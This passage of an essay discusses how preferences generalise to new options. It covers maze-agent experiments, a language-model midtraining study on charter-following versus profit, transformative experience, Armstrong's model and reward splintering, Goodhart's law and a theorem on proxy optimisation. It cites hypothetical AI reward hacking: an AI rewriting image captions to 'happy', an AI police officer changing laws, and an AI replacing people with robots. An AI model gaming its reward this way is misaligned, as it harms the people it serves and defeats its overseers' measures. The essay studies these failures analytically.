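2. The simulated agent reaches a lone goal object with probability p = exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)).
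3. Simulated training changes the ten numbers in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases p + τh(p). The function h(p) is largest when p is one half, so this term favours some randomness and keeps the score from rising forever. With no distractor, the goal's score settles near 1/τ.
4. If there is a second goal, its training starts from the numbers that the first stage produced.
5. The final scores go into the logit formula, with a score of zero for reaching neither object.

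The researchers chose S, τ and a common starting value to match the agents' observed choices. Together these are 57 numbers, the same for all 298 agents.

A simplified calculation shows why order matters. The fitted τ is about 0.7, so each stage raises its goal's score to about 1.43. If training on one characteristic doesn't affect the others, the goal's colour and shape share the increase in proportion to their learning rates, which the fitted matrix puts at 4.5 for red, 8.9 for cross and 3.5 for diamond. Starting from zero, we get these values:

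| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

In the third row, the agent already values red at 0.81 when training on the red cross begins. The red cross's value has to rise by only 0.63 to reach 1.43, and two thirds of that increase goes to "cross". The agent has less to learn about crosses because going to red objects already earns most of the reward. Brown and Young saw a sign of this in training. Some agents' performance didn't drop when the goal changed, because the new goal had a characteristic they already pursued. If the goals were a blue diamond and a red cross, each stage would change different values, so their order wouldn't matter in this simplified version.

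The full matrix also allows training on one characteristic to change the value of another. For example, training on diamonds raises the value of circles and lowers that of rings. An agent can therefore value a new shape before being trained on it. But the researchers estimated this effect from choices that included circles, so they couldn't have predicted it for a shape that no agent had yet faced.

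To test the model, Brown and Young fitted it to three quarters of the training histories and predicted the rest. The predictions were off by 0.153 on average, close to 0.125, the lowest error possible for a sum of colour and shape fitted to each agent's own choices. Fitted to all the data, the model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% if we ignore episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the latest goal scored 77.3% and 71.7%. Ignoring the order of the goals lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on either measure, so order effects are real but explain little of the variation.

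In a harder test, Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one goal and used it to predict those with two. The gap rose to 0.185, still about half that of random guessing. However, all these tests held out only training histories, not objects. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single random seed, one type of network and one training algorithm. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed alone could reverse a preference, so a prediction for one training history may fit the average agent with that history better than a particular one.

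### What behaviour alone can guarantee

Brown and Young could learn from hundreds of similar agents. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study what an observer can guarantee about an agent's choices in a new environment from its behaviour and its results in a familiar one. They make three main assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had an internal model of cause and effect, and this model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the familiar environment. They call this "grounding".
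- The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model.
- The observer can see the utility that the agent maximises, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The observer then tries to bound the *preference gap*, which is how much more expected utility the agent assigns to the first of two decisions than to the second in the new environment. If every possible value of the gap is above zero, the agent won't choose the second decision.

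In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, whose effects can depend on blood pressure. Out of 100 patients, 40 have blood pressure at level 1. Treatment B helps all 40, and A helps 20. Suppose every patient also takes a drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1. The other 60 were never at that level in the data, and they may differ from the first 40 in ways nobody recorded. The agent's model could imply that at level 1 A helps all 60 and B helps none, which makes the totals 80 for A and 40 for B. It could also imply the reverse, with 20 for A and 100 for B. The preference gap in favour of B can therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

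The guarantee improves when the new environment resembles the old one. If 80 of the 100 patients were already at level 1, and the treatments helped the same proportions of them, B would help at least 80 people and A at most 60, so the agent would certainly prefer B. Observing the agent in several environments can also narrow the range. But if we know only that blood pressure will work differently, and not how, the gap can be anything from −1 to 1, regardless of the data.

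Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the probabilities in the agent's model can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total, the worst case for B falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the agent maximises a proxy that indicates health at least 90% of the time when the patient is healthy, the worst case falls to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to health, the agent's behaviour provides no bound.

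The last case applies to the yellow line. The researchers knew the reward, but an agent that pursued yellow would have earned as much of it in training as one that pursued lines. To predict which object an agent will choose next, they need evidence or an assumption about how such agents generalise, like the weighted sum for the drinks.

### From mazes to language models

Training can leave the same ambiguity in language models, but between motives instead of colours. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews. The dispatcher can follow a charter, whose rules never mention cost, or choose the cheapest crews. They first trained two versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents. One version's documents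 described dispatchers who follow the charter, and the other's described dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both versions on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

In tests where the two motives conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximised profit 92% of the time. The example decisions were the same for both and didn't determine which motive to follow, so the difference came from the earlier documents.

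This influence was easy to weaken. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions that favoured the opposite motive, charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first version and profit-maximising fell from 92% to 46% in the second. In the mazes, however, earlier goals survived a whole second stage of training. One likely reason is that an agent learning to reach a lone red cross loses nothing by continuing to value blue diamonds, whereas each of the 164 decisions went against the earlier motive. The effect also depended on the training method. In a smaller model, reading about the charter increased charter-following by 34% when followed by supervised training on ambiguous examples, but by only 8% when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

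Researchers can also use prompts to influence which characteristic a model learns. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports an experiment that trained a language model on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts already elicited Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but mostly didn't learn to answer in Spanish. This resembles the maze agent that already went to red objects and so learned little about crosses.

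Given these experiments, it is reasonable to expect that ambiguous training will also leave a large model's goals undetermined, and that earlier training will sometimes determine them. There is much less reason to expect the details of the maze results to hold for such models. The influence of shape partly reflects how image-processing networks work. Brown and Young's model needs a short list of characteristics and many trained agents, but developers can't retrain a frontier model hundreds of times to see how its preferences vary with the random seed. The dispatcher's world is also simple, and Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once.

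Tests in which a model's motives conflict can reveal differences that asking the model about its motives does not. The version that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time knew its clauses about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. Reports of this kind, which Dietrich and List suggest as further evidence about people, would not have distinguished these two models.

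## When the list of characteristics is incomplete or stops fitting

The researchers who built the mazes knew that every object had a colour and a shape because they had drawn the objects. Anyone who describes real options has to guess which characteristics matter. Their list may omit something people care about, or the world may change so that a new option seems to have a listed characteristic in one sense and lack it in another.

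### Characteristics that never varied

Suppose we add alcohol to the list as a third characteristic, with weight w₃. Every drink at the café was free of alcohol, so w₃ drops out of the difference between any two drinks' scores. The café's 1,000 orders fit equally well whether w₃ is −100, 0 or 100. A million more orders of these drinks wouldn't help us estimate w₃, just as more judgments of music alone and cycling alone didn't help us learn how the two interact.

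A characteristic that every option shares, such as the safety of the drinks, is just as hard to detect. If safety adds 50 points to every score, exp(50) multiplies both the numerator and denominator of the logit formula and cancels, so the predicted shares stay the same. The orders alone would therefore give an analyst no evidence that customers care about safety, although most would surely refuse a poisonous drink however well it quenched their thirst.

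Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes a driverless car that learns by imitating recorded trips to the airport. On every trip, the passengers survived, their luggage stayed intact and the car was yellow. The recordings give the system no reason to value the passengers' survival above the car's colour. Armstrong also imagines an AI that learns about happiness from examples of happy and sad people. Because everyone in the examples was human, nothing showed that being human matters, and the AI ends up replacing people with humanoid robots.

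A car that only imitates recorded trips will do little harm, because its own trips will resemble them. It becomes dangerous when it looks for trips faster than any in the recordings. There are theorems about when an optimiser will sacrifice characteristics missing from its list.

### Missing characteristics that did vary

If an unlisted characteristic did vary, the analyst can sometimes detect it from people's choices. Suppose the tenant turns down a flat that is larger, cheaper and closer to work than the one she takes. No sensible weights on size, rent and travel time can explain this, so the analyst knows that the list is missing something, perhaps that the flat she turned down was damp.

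*Revealed Preference Analysis of Characteristics Models* (Blow, Browning and Crawford, 2008) applies this kind of reasoning to Danish consumers' milk purchases. When a person's purchases fit a characteristics model, an economist can work out how much that person values a little more of each characteristic, sometimes exactly and sometimes only within bounds. When the purchases don't fit, an attribute missing from the data may explain them. Economists should be careful with such explanations, because an unmeasured attribute can explain a great deal if they are free to choose how much of it each product has.

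Missing characteristics can also lead to wrong predictions without producing any choice that looks odd. Suppose the tenant gives 1 point to each square metre and takes off 2 points for each decibel of street noise. In the flats she has seen, every extra 10 square metres came with 2 decibels less noise. An analyst who doesn't record noise will find that 10 square metres are worth 14 points to her, 10 for the space and 4 for the quiet. This weight fits all her past choices and fails only when noise doesn't fall with size as it did in those flats. If a new flat is 20 square metres larger than her present one and just as noisy, he will predict a gain of 28 points, when the true gain is 20.

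### Missing characteristics of the setting

A missing characteristic can also belong to the setting of a choice, as in Dietrich and List's example of luxury goods. An analyst who has never observed such a setting can mispredict choices between unchanged options. A shopper who always bought the cheaper of two plain yoghurts might start to care about packaging when premium brands are beside them, and buy the more expensive of the two. The analyst may fail to predict this even after listing every property of the two yoghurts that the shopper cares about.

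Dietrich and List's advice to observe a representative range of contexts reduces this risk for existing shops the analyst hasn't visited. It can't do much about inventions, because no sample of shops in 1990 could have included one that sold smartphones.

Lancaster's method has the same limit, since it predicts demand for new goods only if they have no new characteristics. As with the rocking houseboat, an economist can measure a new characteristic without knowing what it is worth to the consumer, and the consumer may not know either.

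### Experiences that are hard to value in advance

Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that people sometimes can't value an experience until they have had it. She starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour, but she learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves the room and sees something red. In Lancaster's terms, before she leaves, Mary can fill in every entry in the column of B for a red rose, but she can't say what the redness is worth to her.

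Paul argues that Mary can't get round this by using characteristics she does know. If someone told her that seeing red would bring her joy, she could try to value the experience as she values other joys. But she still wouldn't know what it is like to feel joy while seeing red, because joy and redness may interact.

Paul applies the argument to the decision to have a first child. Many people make it by imagining what being a parent would be like for them and comparing this with a life without children. Her argument has four steps:

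1. To choose rationally between outcomes, a person has to be able to estimate their values, at least roughly.
2. If she decides by asking what each life would be like for her, the values depend on what it is like to live it.
3. Having a child of one's own is unlike any other human experience, so she can't work out what it is like from experiences she has already had.
4. She therefore can't estimate the value of having a child, and a choice made on this basis isn't rational.

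The conclusion applies equally to people who decide against having children, because they rely on the same comparison. It doesn't follow that becoming a parent is irrational, since people can have other reasons for it. But Paul points out that these reasons don't always remove the problem. Someone who wants to pass on her genes still has to weigh that desire against what raising the child will be like, which could be good or bad enough to outweigh it.

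Having a child can also change what a person wants. *Transformative Experience* (Villiger, 2024), a review of the debate that followed Paul's 2014 book, distinguishes epistemic transformation, which teaches a person something she couldn't have learned otherwise, from personal transformation, which changes her point of view. For Paul, having a child usually involves both. This gives the prospective parent a second difficulty. Even if she could predict perfectly how she will feel about her life, she would still have to decide whether to judge it by her present preferences or her later ones.

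### Resemblance, testimony and the value of discovery

*Expecting the Unexpected* replies that a new experience usually resembles known ones, so we have some knowledge of what it is like. That partial knowledge is often enough to assign probabilities to how desirable we would find it.

Decision theory can work with such probabilities. Suppose a woman values a life without children at 3. She thinks being a parent has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her, a 30% chance of being worth 0 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. The expected value of being a parent is 6 + 0 − 2 = 4, which is more than 3. She can calculate this without knowing what any of the three possible lives as a parent would feel like.

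The woman can base her probabilities on related experiences. She may have cared for a small nephew, gone without sleep for weeks, loved someone who depended on her, or made a promise she couldn't take back. Each differs from having a child but shares what we could call a higher-order characteristic with it, such as being exhausting or irreversible. The disagreement with Paul is then about how much of the value of having a child depends on these shared characteristics. This reply seems stronger for prospective parents than for Mary, who has seen only black, white and grey and has little to compare red with. But if a parent's love for her own child outweighs all the shared characteristics, the woman's estimates may be too vague to help her.

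She could also ask parents. Their testimony helps if they resemble her in what they enjoy and find hard, so she has to extend their valuations to herself, much as an economist extends a ranking to a new good. Personal transformation makes this harder. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. His followers tell you to accept, but they are judging life as a vampire by the preferences they have as vampires. Their enthusiasm is good evidence that you would be glad afterwards, but much weaker evidence that the change would serve anything you care about now.

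Another answer, which philosophers call the revelation solution, is that a person can choose a transformative experience because she wants to find out what it is like. Discovery is a characteristic she already has some experience of, for example from moving abroad or learning to swim. But remaining childless into old age would be a discovery too, and so would many experiences she would hate. Choices such as having a child also affect other people, so her curiosity is not the only interest at stake.

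In some transformations, a person has no warning that the usual method is about to fail. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, love changes people little by little. Smiling at a new acquaintance isn't transformative, nor is having coffee with them, or dinner after that. A person can predict fairly well from each step how much she will enjoy the next, and still end up with preferences she couldn't have predicted at the start.

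### Discovering a new consequence

Paul's prospective parent at least knows that having a child is a possible outcome. People also discover consequences they had never considered. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a theory of this "growing awareness" called reverse Bayesianism.

Suppose a patient with migraines can take drug A or drug B. As far as she knows, each drug will either cure her or do nothing. In Karni and Vierø's theory, a state of the world specifies what each available act would lead to, so there are four states. She then learns that a drug might cure her migraines but permanently take away her sense of smell. With three possible consequences for each drug there are nine states, five of them new. Suppose she gives the new states a total probability of 0.2 and, because the warning concerned drug A, divides it between the two in which only A affects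 her sense of smell:

| State | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Both drugs cure her | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Only A cures her | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Only B cures her | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Neither does anything | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A cures her but takes away smell, B cures her | – | 0.12 |
| A cures her but takes away smell, B does nothing | – | 0.08 |

In the theory, each of the four old states loses the same proportion of its probability, here a fifth, so the ratios between them stay the same. She still thinks it twice as likely that both drugs work as that only B does. Karni and Vierø derive this from the assumption that discovering a new consequence doesn't change how she ranks bets on the old states. They also assume that she ranks gambles among the old consequences as before, so the values of those consequences carry over.

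The theory doesn't determine the total probability of the new states or the value of the new consequence. Let doing nothing be worth 0, a full cure 1, and a cure without a sense of smell x. Before the discovery, drug A was better, with an expected value of 0.7 compared with 0.6 for B. Now A is worth 0.56 + 0.2x, while B is still worth 0.6. She should take A if x is greater than 0.2 and B if it is less. Her earlier preferences don't constrain x, because she had never ranked a gamble that included losing her sense of smell.

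She could try to estimate x from shared characteristics. She may once have lost her sense of smell for a week during a heavy cold, and may remember how dull her food was. A theory like Lancaster's can then give a value for x, which Karni and Vierø's leaves unspecified, provided that a lifetime without smell is enough like a week without it. Karni and Vierø's assumption that her old values stay the same is also safer when she first learns of the risk than after she has lost her sense of smell. Reading a warning on a packet probably won't change how much she wants to stop having migraines, but years without smell might change how she values many things.

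### Characteristics that come apart

A complete list that has worked for years can also stop fitting. Daylight has always been on the tenant's list, and she judges it by how bright the rooms are at noon. She now views a basement flat with ceiling panels that imitate the sky. The rooms are as bright as any she has lived in, but none of the light comes from the sun, so she can't say how much daylight the flat has.

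Armstrong calls this *model splintering*. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he defines it as what happens when the concepts underlying someone's goals break down. Concept extrapolation is his name for extending a concept past that point. He treats splintering as a matter of degree, ranging from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes in our understanding of what the world consists of.

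Sometimes an old concept has only one plausible successor. Energy in Einstein's physics isn't quite the same as energy in Newton's, but physicists had little doubt about which new quantity corresponded to the old one. Armstrong told AXRP that temperature has at least two successors: the physical quantity that relates a system's energy to its entropy, and the feeling of heat or cold that neuroscientists study. An instruction to keep people warm is clear enough as long as warm rooms feel warm, but it becomes ambiguous if someone invents a pill that makes a freezing room feel pleasant.

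A moral concept can also split into several separate ones. People in societies that prized honour probably thought of it as one thing, but it covered reputation, keeping to a code of conduct, chastity, and readiness to take revenge, among many other things. Armstrong asks what would have happened if Homer had been able to program an AI to increase people's honour. He expects the concept of happiness to split in the same way.

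At present, happy people tend to smile, say they are happy, have friends, enjoy reasonable health and remember their lives from one day to the next. We rarely need to ask which of these are part of happiness and which only accompany it. But someone with paralysed facial muscles can clearly be happy without smiling. Armstrong's harder case is anterograde amnesia, which leaves people unable to form new memories. Someone with this condition may laugh and say she is enjoying herself but have no memory of it an hour later, and it is less clear whether she is truly happy.

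The answer matters little if we only want a useful word, since we could stretch "happiness" to cover her or invent another term. It matters much more when "happiness" names a goal. If designers tell an AI to increase happiness and it concludes that people with amnesia don't have the true kind, it can freely sacrifice their enjoyment for its other goals. Armstrong would count these people as happy, but not a simple program that prints "I am happy" for ever. He thinks people will have to decide such cases, though some answers are clearly better than others. Statues of happy people, for example, shouldn't count.

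### When a reward is only re-expressed

Armstrong's formal account shows when a change of description is harmless. In a model M = {F, E, Q}, F is the set of characteristics the model can describe, which he calls features, and E is the set of situations it applies to, which he calls environments. Q gives probabilities, such as how likely one characteristic is given another. A reward function R scores each environment, as a value function scores options.

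A *refinement* is a new model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, that covers every situation the old model covered and improves on it in some way, for example by being more accurate. A map q translates from the new model to the old one, usually by leaving out details that the old model couldn't express. The map needn't apply to the whole of E*, because the new model may include situations for which the old one had no description. A new reward function R* is a *refactoring* of R if

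R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every environment e that q can translate. In other words, it has to give the old scores to the old situations.

Suppose an AI serves customers, who each click "happy" (c = 1) or "disappointed" (c = 0) at the end. Its reward during training is R = c. The AI then starts to record whether customers arrive in a good mood. If the training examples included every combination of mood and click, q can translate every situation by leaving out the mood. The only refactoring is then R* = c, so the AI has only re-expressed its reward in a richer vocabulary.

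Next, the AI starts to record whether customers smile (s = 1) or not (s = 0). Suppose every customer who clicked "happy" in training smiled, and no one else did. "Reward clicks" and "reward smiles" then describe the same scores. If smiles and clicks also always go together outside training, the two goals still don't conflict, because the AI can pursue either and achieve both.

The conflict appears when the AI meets customers who smile and leave without answering, and bored customers who click "happy" at random:

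| Customer | Click c | Smile s | Reward for clicks | Reward for smiles | Half for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, in training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disappointed, in training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smiles and leaves | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bored, clicks at random | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The map q can translate only the first two rows. A refactoring must give them scores of 1 and 0, but may give the last two any scores. Even "reward clicks, except on the third of March" is a refactoring if no training took place on that date. If such rules counted, any new situation would make the reward ambiguous, so Armstrong considers only "natural" refactorings, roughly those that are simple to state. *Reward splintering* occurs when there is no unique natural refactoring. It occurs here because rewarding clicks and rewarding smiles are both simple but give different scores.

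The definition is only as precise as the word "simple". Armstrong points out that it matters a lot whether a model's vocabulary contains "temperature" or "divergence from standard temperatures", because a rule that is short in one vocabulary can be long in the other. He would prefer to talk about degrees of naturalness and splintering.

### How much the ambiguity matters

One of Armstrong's measures of splintering takes account of what the AI is able to do. Let r stand for a candidate reward function, and let f(r) be its weight, which is larger if r is simple and fits the training examples closely. Let m(r) be the highest expected reward that the AI could get, as measured by r, if it pursued r alone. The measure is

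Σ f(r)m(r) − m(Σ f(r)r)

where Σ means the sum over all candidates. The first term imagines that the AI could do its best for each candidate separately. The second is the most it can achieve with a single plan for the weighted mixture.

Suppose clicks and smiles are the only candidates, each with a weight of ½. The AI can pester customers until they all click "happy" without smiling, or tell jokes that make them all smile and forget the survey. The first term is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and the second is ½, so the measure is 0.5. If good service would make 90% of customers both smile and click, the second term rises to 0.9 and the measure falls to 0.1. It falls because one plan now scores well on both rewards, even though the rewards still give different scores for a customer who only clicks or only smiles.

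An AI can also miss an ambiguity because of the order in which it learns things. Suppose it finishes training before it has noticed smiles. It then meets the customers who smile and leave, sees only that they didn't click, and gives them a reward of 0. When it later starts to record smiles, every customer in its current model already has a reward, so nothing looks ambiguous. But if it described the training examples again with smiles included, it would find no reason in them to reward clicks rather than smiles. Armstrong therefore recommends that an AI compare its current model with the training environment, and not just with its previous model.

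Designers also can't easily prevent the problem by listing all the parts of a characteristic in advance, because the parts worth listing depend on which ones later vary separately. Armstrong described on AXRP a set of images that show either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two characteristics, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could equally well use hundreds, such as the upper-left curve of each zero. Dividing the images into top and bottom is useful if the computer later encounters a zero above a one, but it needs a different division if it encounters digits whose left and right halves don't match.

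Characteristics that used to occur together can separate even when the AI has learned no new concepts, as colour and shape did for the agents trained on yellow lines. An AI can also separate them itself. In another of Armstrong's examples for AXRP, the reward depended on images in which smiling people had the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people had "sad". Once the AI could change the text, it produced unsmiling people with the word "happy". Similarly, an AI police officer may learn to enforce the law while it has no influence over the law's content. If it gains that influence, it could enforce the law perfectly by changing it to permit whatever people already do.

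### New entries and decisions about old ones

Suppose the basement flat also has radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, and none of the tenant's earlier flats had any. She has to add radon to her list, whereas for the panels she has to decide what "daylight" meant.

Her past choices give no information about the weight of radon, for the same reason that the café's orders gave none about alcohol, but they can limit the value of the light from the panels. Suppose they show that a bright, sunlit room is worth 10 points more to her than a dark one. If we divide daylight into brightness and sunlight, and assume that their values add up, the two weights must sum to 10. As long as she dislikes neither, the light from the panels is worth between 0 and 10 points.

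The tenant can give the new entry, radon, a rough weight based on values she already has, because she knows she cares about her health and can look up how much radon raises the risk of lung cancer. The panels are still as hard to deal with, because she can't use facts about them in the same way to work out whether their light is what she wanted all along.

She might find out by living under them. If she misses the sun within a week, sunlight mattered to her and she had never had to say so. Armstrong separates preferences like this, which people have but haven't expressed in enough detail, from undetermined preferences. An AI needs more feedback from people to learn the first kind, but feedback isn't enough for the second, because people have no settled view to report and their answers may depend on the wording of the question.

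The same discovery can require both repairs. A designer who learns about anterograde amnesia can add "forms new memories" to the list and ask people how much they would give to keep that ability. Most would probably give a great deal. She could use their answers to weight the new entry, but she would still have to decide whether an hour that someone enjoys and then forgets counts as happiness.

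## Why strong optimisation finds the errors

A designer can check a score by comparing it with people's judgments of typical options. But an agent that maximises the score chooses the option with the highest score, which can rank first either because it is very good or because its score is much too high. A mistake about one option in a million hardly affects the score's average accuracy, but it determines what the agent does if that option comes first.

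### What an additive score ranks first

Suppose the tenant's score adds up points for ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as a balcony, a lift and a quiet street, and she likes all ten. A flat with all ten gets the highest score, whatever the weights. If half of all flats have each characteristic, independently of the others, only one flat in 1,024 has them all. Someone who has seen 700 flats has about an even chance of never having seen such a flat. With twenty characteristics, the proportion falls to about one in a million. Desirable characteristics also tend not to occur together, as with space and a central location in the tenant's flats, so the top combination is usually even rarer.

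Because the top option has all ten characteristics, it also contains every possible interaction between them, including all 45 pairs. An average flat contains only about 11 of those pairs. If any two characteristics go badly together, as music and cycling did in the earlier example, the top option is certain to have both. A tenant who can only choose from the flats on the market may never find one with all ten characteristics, but an agent that can design and build flats will build it.

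### Two errors that grow

Let z be the number of spoonfuls of sugar in a jug of lemonade. The score is z, but the true value is z − 0.05z², because too much sugar spoils the drink. Every jug anyone has tasted had between 0 and 2 spoonfuls.

| Spoonfuls (z) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | −15 |

For the familiar jugs, the score is never wrong by more than 0.2, and it ranks every pair correctly. If the jugs are spread evenly over the range, the correlation between score and true value is 0.9996. The best straight-line fit to the true values would have no error above 0.034, but it would also keep rising for ever, whereas the true value peaks at 10 spoonfuls. An agent with a large supply of sugar goes past this peak because the score keeps rising in proportion to z, while the error grows with the square of z.

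In the lemonade example, the score includes the right characteristic but gets its effect wrong at high amounts. A score can also fail by leaving a characteristic out. Suppose a hospital has ten nurses, of whom x work in surgery and y in aftercare. The true value of their work is √x + √y, so each extra nurse in a department adds less than the one before. The score is √x, which counts only surgery. In the past, the hospital always assigned equal numbers to the two departments, so the true value was twice the score, and the score ranked every past arrangement correctly.

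An agent takes over when each department has three nurses and four are unassigned. It sends the unassigned nurses to surgery, then starts moving nurses out of aftercare:

| Surgery (x) | Aftercare (y) | Score, √x | True value, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The score rises at every step, while the true value rises and then falls. Moving the last nurse out of aftercare adds 0.16 to the value of surgery and subtracts 1 from the value of aftercare. The hospital ends up worse off than at the start, even with four more nurses. Five nurses in each department would have been worth 4.47.

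### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when a government tries to use them for control. People now apply his law to many different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides them into four kinds.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If a score equals the true value plus a random error, the options with the highest scores tend to have both high true values and errors in their favour. If the true value and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, an option that scores 6 points above the mean will, on average, have a true value only 3 points above it. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that regressional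 failure is the easiest kind to deal with, because a statistician can correct for it by lowering her estimates of the top scorers.

*Extremal* failure occurs when options with extreme scores differ from the options used to establish the link between score and value. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In the first, the formula leaves out terms that become important only at extreme values, as in the lemonade example. In the second, the formula is correct for the familiar cases, but a different relationship holds elsewhere. For instance, wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate.

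*Causal* failure occurs when someone's action breaks the link between the score and the goal. A teacher who changes her pupils' grades raises the measure of learning without teaching them anything. Wind speed may be a good guide to where to build windmills, but building many in one area can slow the wind.

*Adversarial* failure involves other agents with their own goals. A landlord who learns which ten characteristics the tenant counts can provide all ten and save money on everything else. Manheim and Garrabrant also cite the supposed case of a bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras for the reward.

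Novelty directly produces extremal failure, which occurs when a search leaves the range of familiar amounts and combinations. Regressional failure does not require novelty, because noise also affects the scores of familiar options. Causal and adversarial failures can occur with or without it. For example, a forged grade is a familiar outcome, but a landlord who builds a flat to match a tenant's list may produce one unlike any the tenant has seen.

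Several kinds can occur together, as in the hospital. If the agent had only chosen among past arrangements, the number of nurses in aftercare would have matched the number in surgery. By staffing the two departments separately, the agent broke the link between the score and the true value and also reached a combination the hospital had never tried.

### What happens to an omitted characteristic

The hospital lost its aftercare because the score gave the agent no reason to keep it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general theorem about such losses. They describe a state of the world by L attributes, their word for characteristics. A person's utility U and a constraint function C are both continuous and rise with each attribute. A robot can reach a state s only if C(s) ≤ 0, so once C(s) = 0, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

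The person gives the robot a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each attribute it includes. The robot then gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible, or keeps raising the proxy without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out has reached its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, so the process wouldn't have settled.

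This may not be a disaster, since an attribute's minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem says when the outcome can be as bad as we like. It has two conditions:

- For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if the robot changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.
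- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on u, on the proxy and on the minimums of the other attributes.

If both conditions hold, a robot that fully optimises the proxy will bring utility down to u or below, whichever optimisation method it uses. If the proxy can only approach its highest value from time to time, utility may recover in between, but it will keep falling back to u or lower.

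The proof starts with all feasible states with utility of at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an unmentioned attribute slightly and raise a mentioned one. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so its utility must be below u. A robot that maximises the proxy score therefore has to leave the set of acceptable states.

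The converse also holds. If the first condition fails, a robot can fully optimise at least one proxy without utility staying below a certain level. Suppose utility is x + y and the constraint is x + y ≤ 10. A robot that maximises x can take from y indefinitely, but each unit it takes adds one unit to x, which is a perfect substitute for y. Utility therefore stays at 10 even when y is −1,000 and x is 1,010.

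Most things people care about aren't perfect substitutes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by how much of the constraint that extra amount uses up. The first condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases and eventually falls towards zero. Roughly, this means the tenth unit of something adds less utility than the first, or uses up more of the constraint. The result assumes that utility and the constraint are both sums over attributes, and that each unit of an attribute uses up at least some fixed amount of the constraint.

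One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure.

Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. Raising revenue and engagement while lowering the other two helps at first, and the total reaches 20 when all four are at 5. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the others are zero, which gives a total of only 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that every choice of two attributes for the proxy eventually leaves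 the designers worse off than at the start.

The assumption that every attribute draws on the same resources is strong. Making a flat quieter doesn't have to make it darker, so an agent that cares only about noise may have no reason to block the windows. The theorem also describes where optimisation ends, and a real agent may stop long before that. The theorem is most worrying when the agent is powerful and controls many resources, because it can then find ways to turn almost anything into a higher score.

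### Rare errors and large errors

A score can contain every important characteristic and still be wrong about some options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the size of rare errors affects what happens when we select the options with the highest scores. They write the measure M as

M = G + ξ

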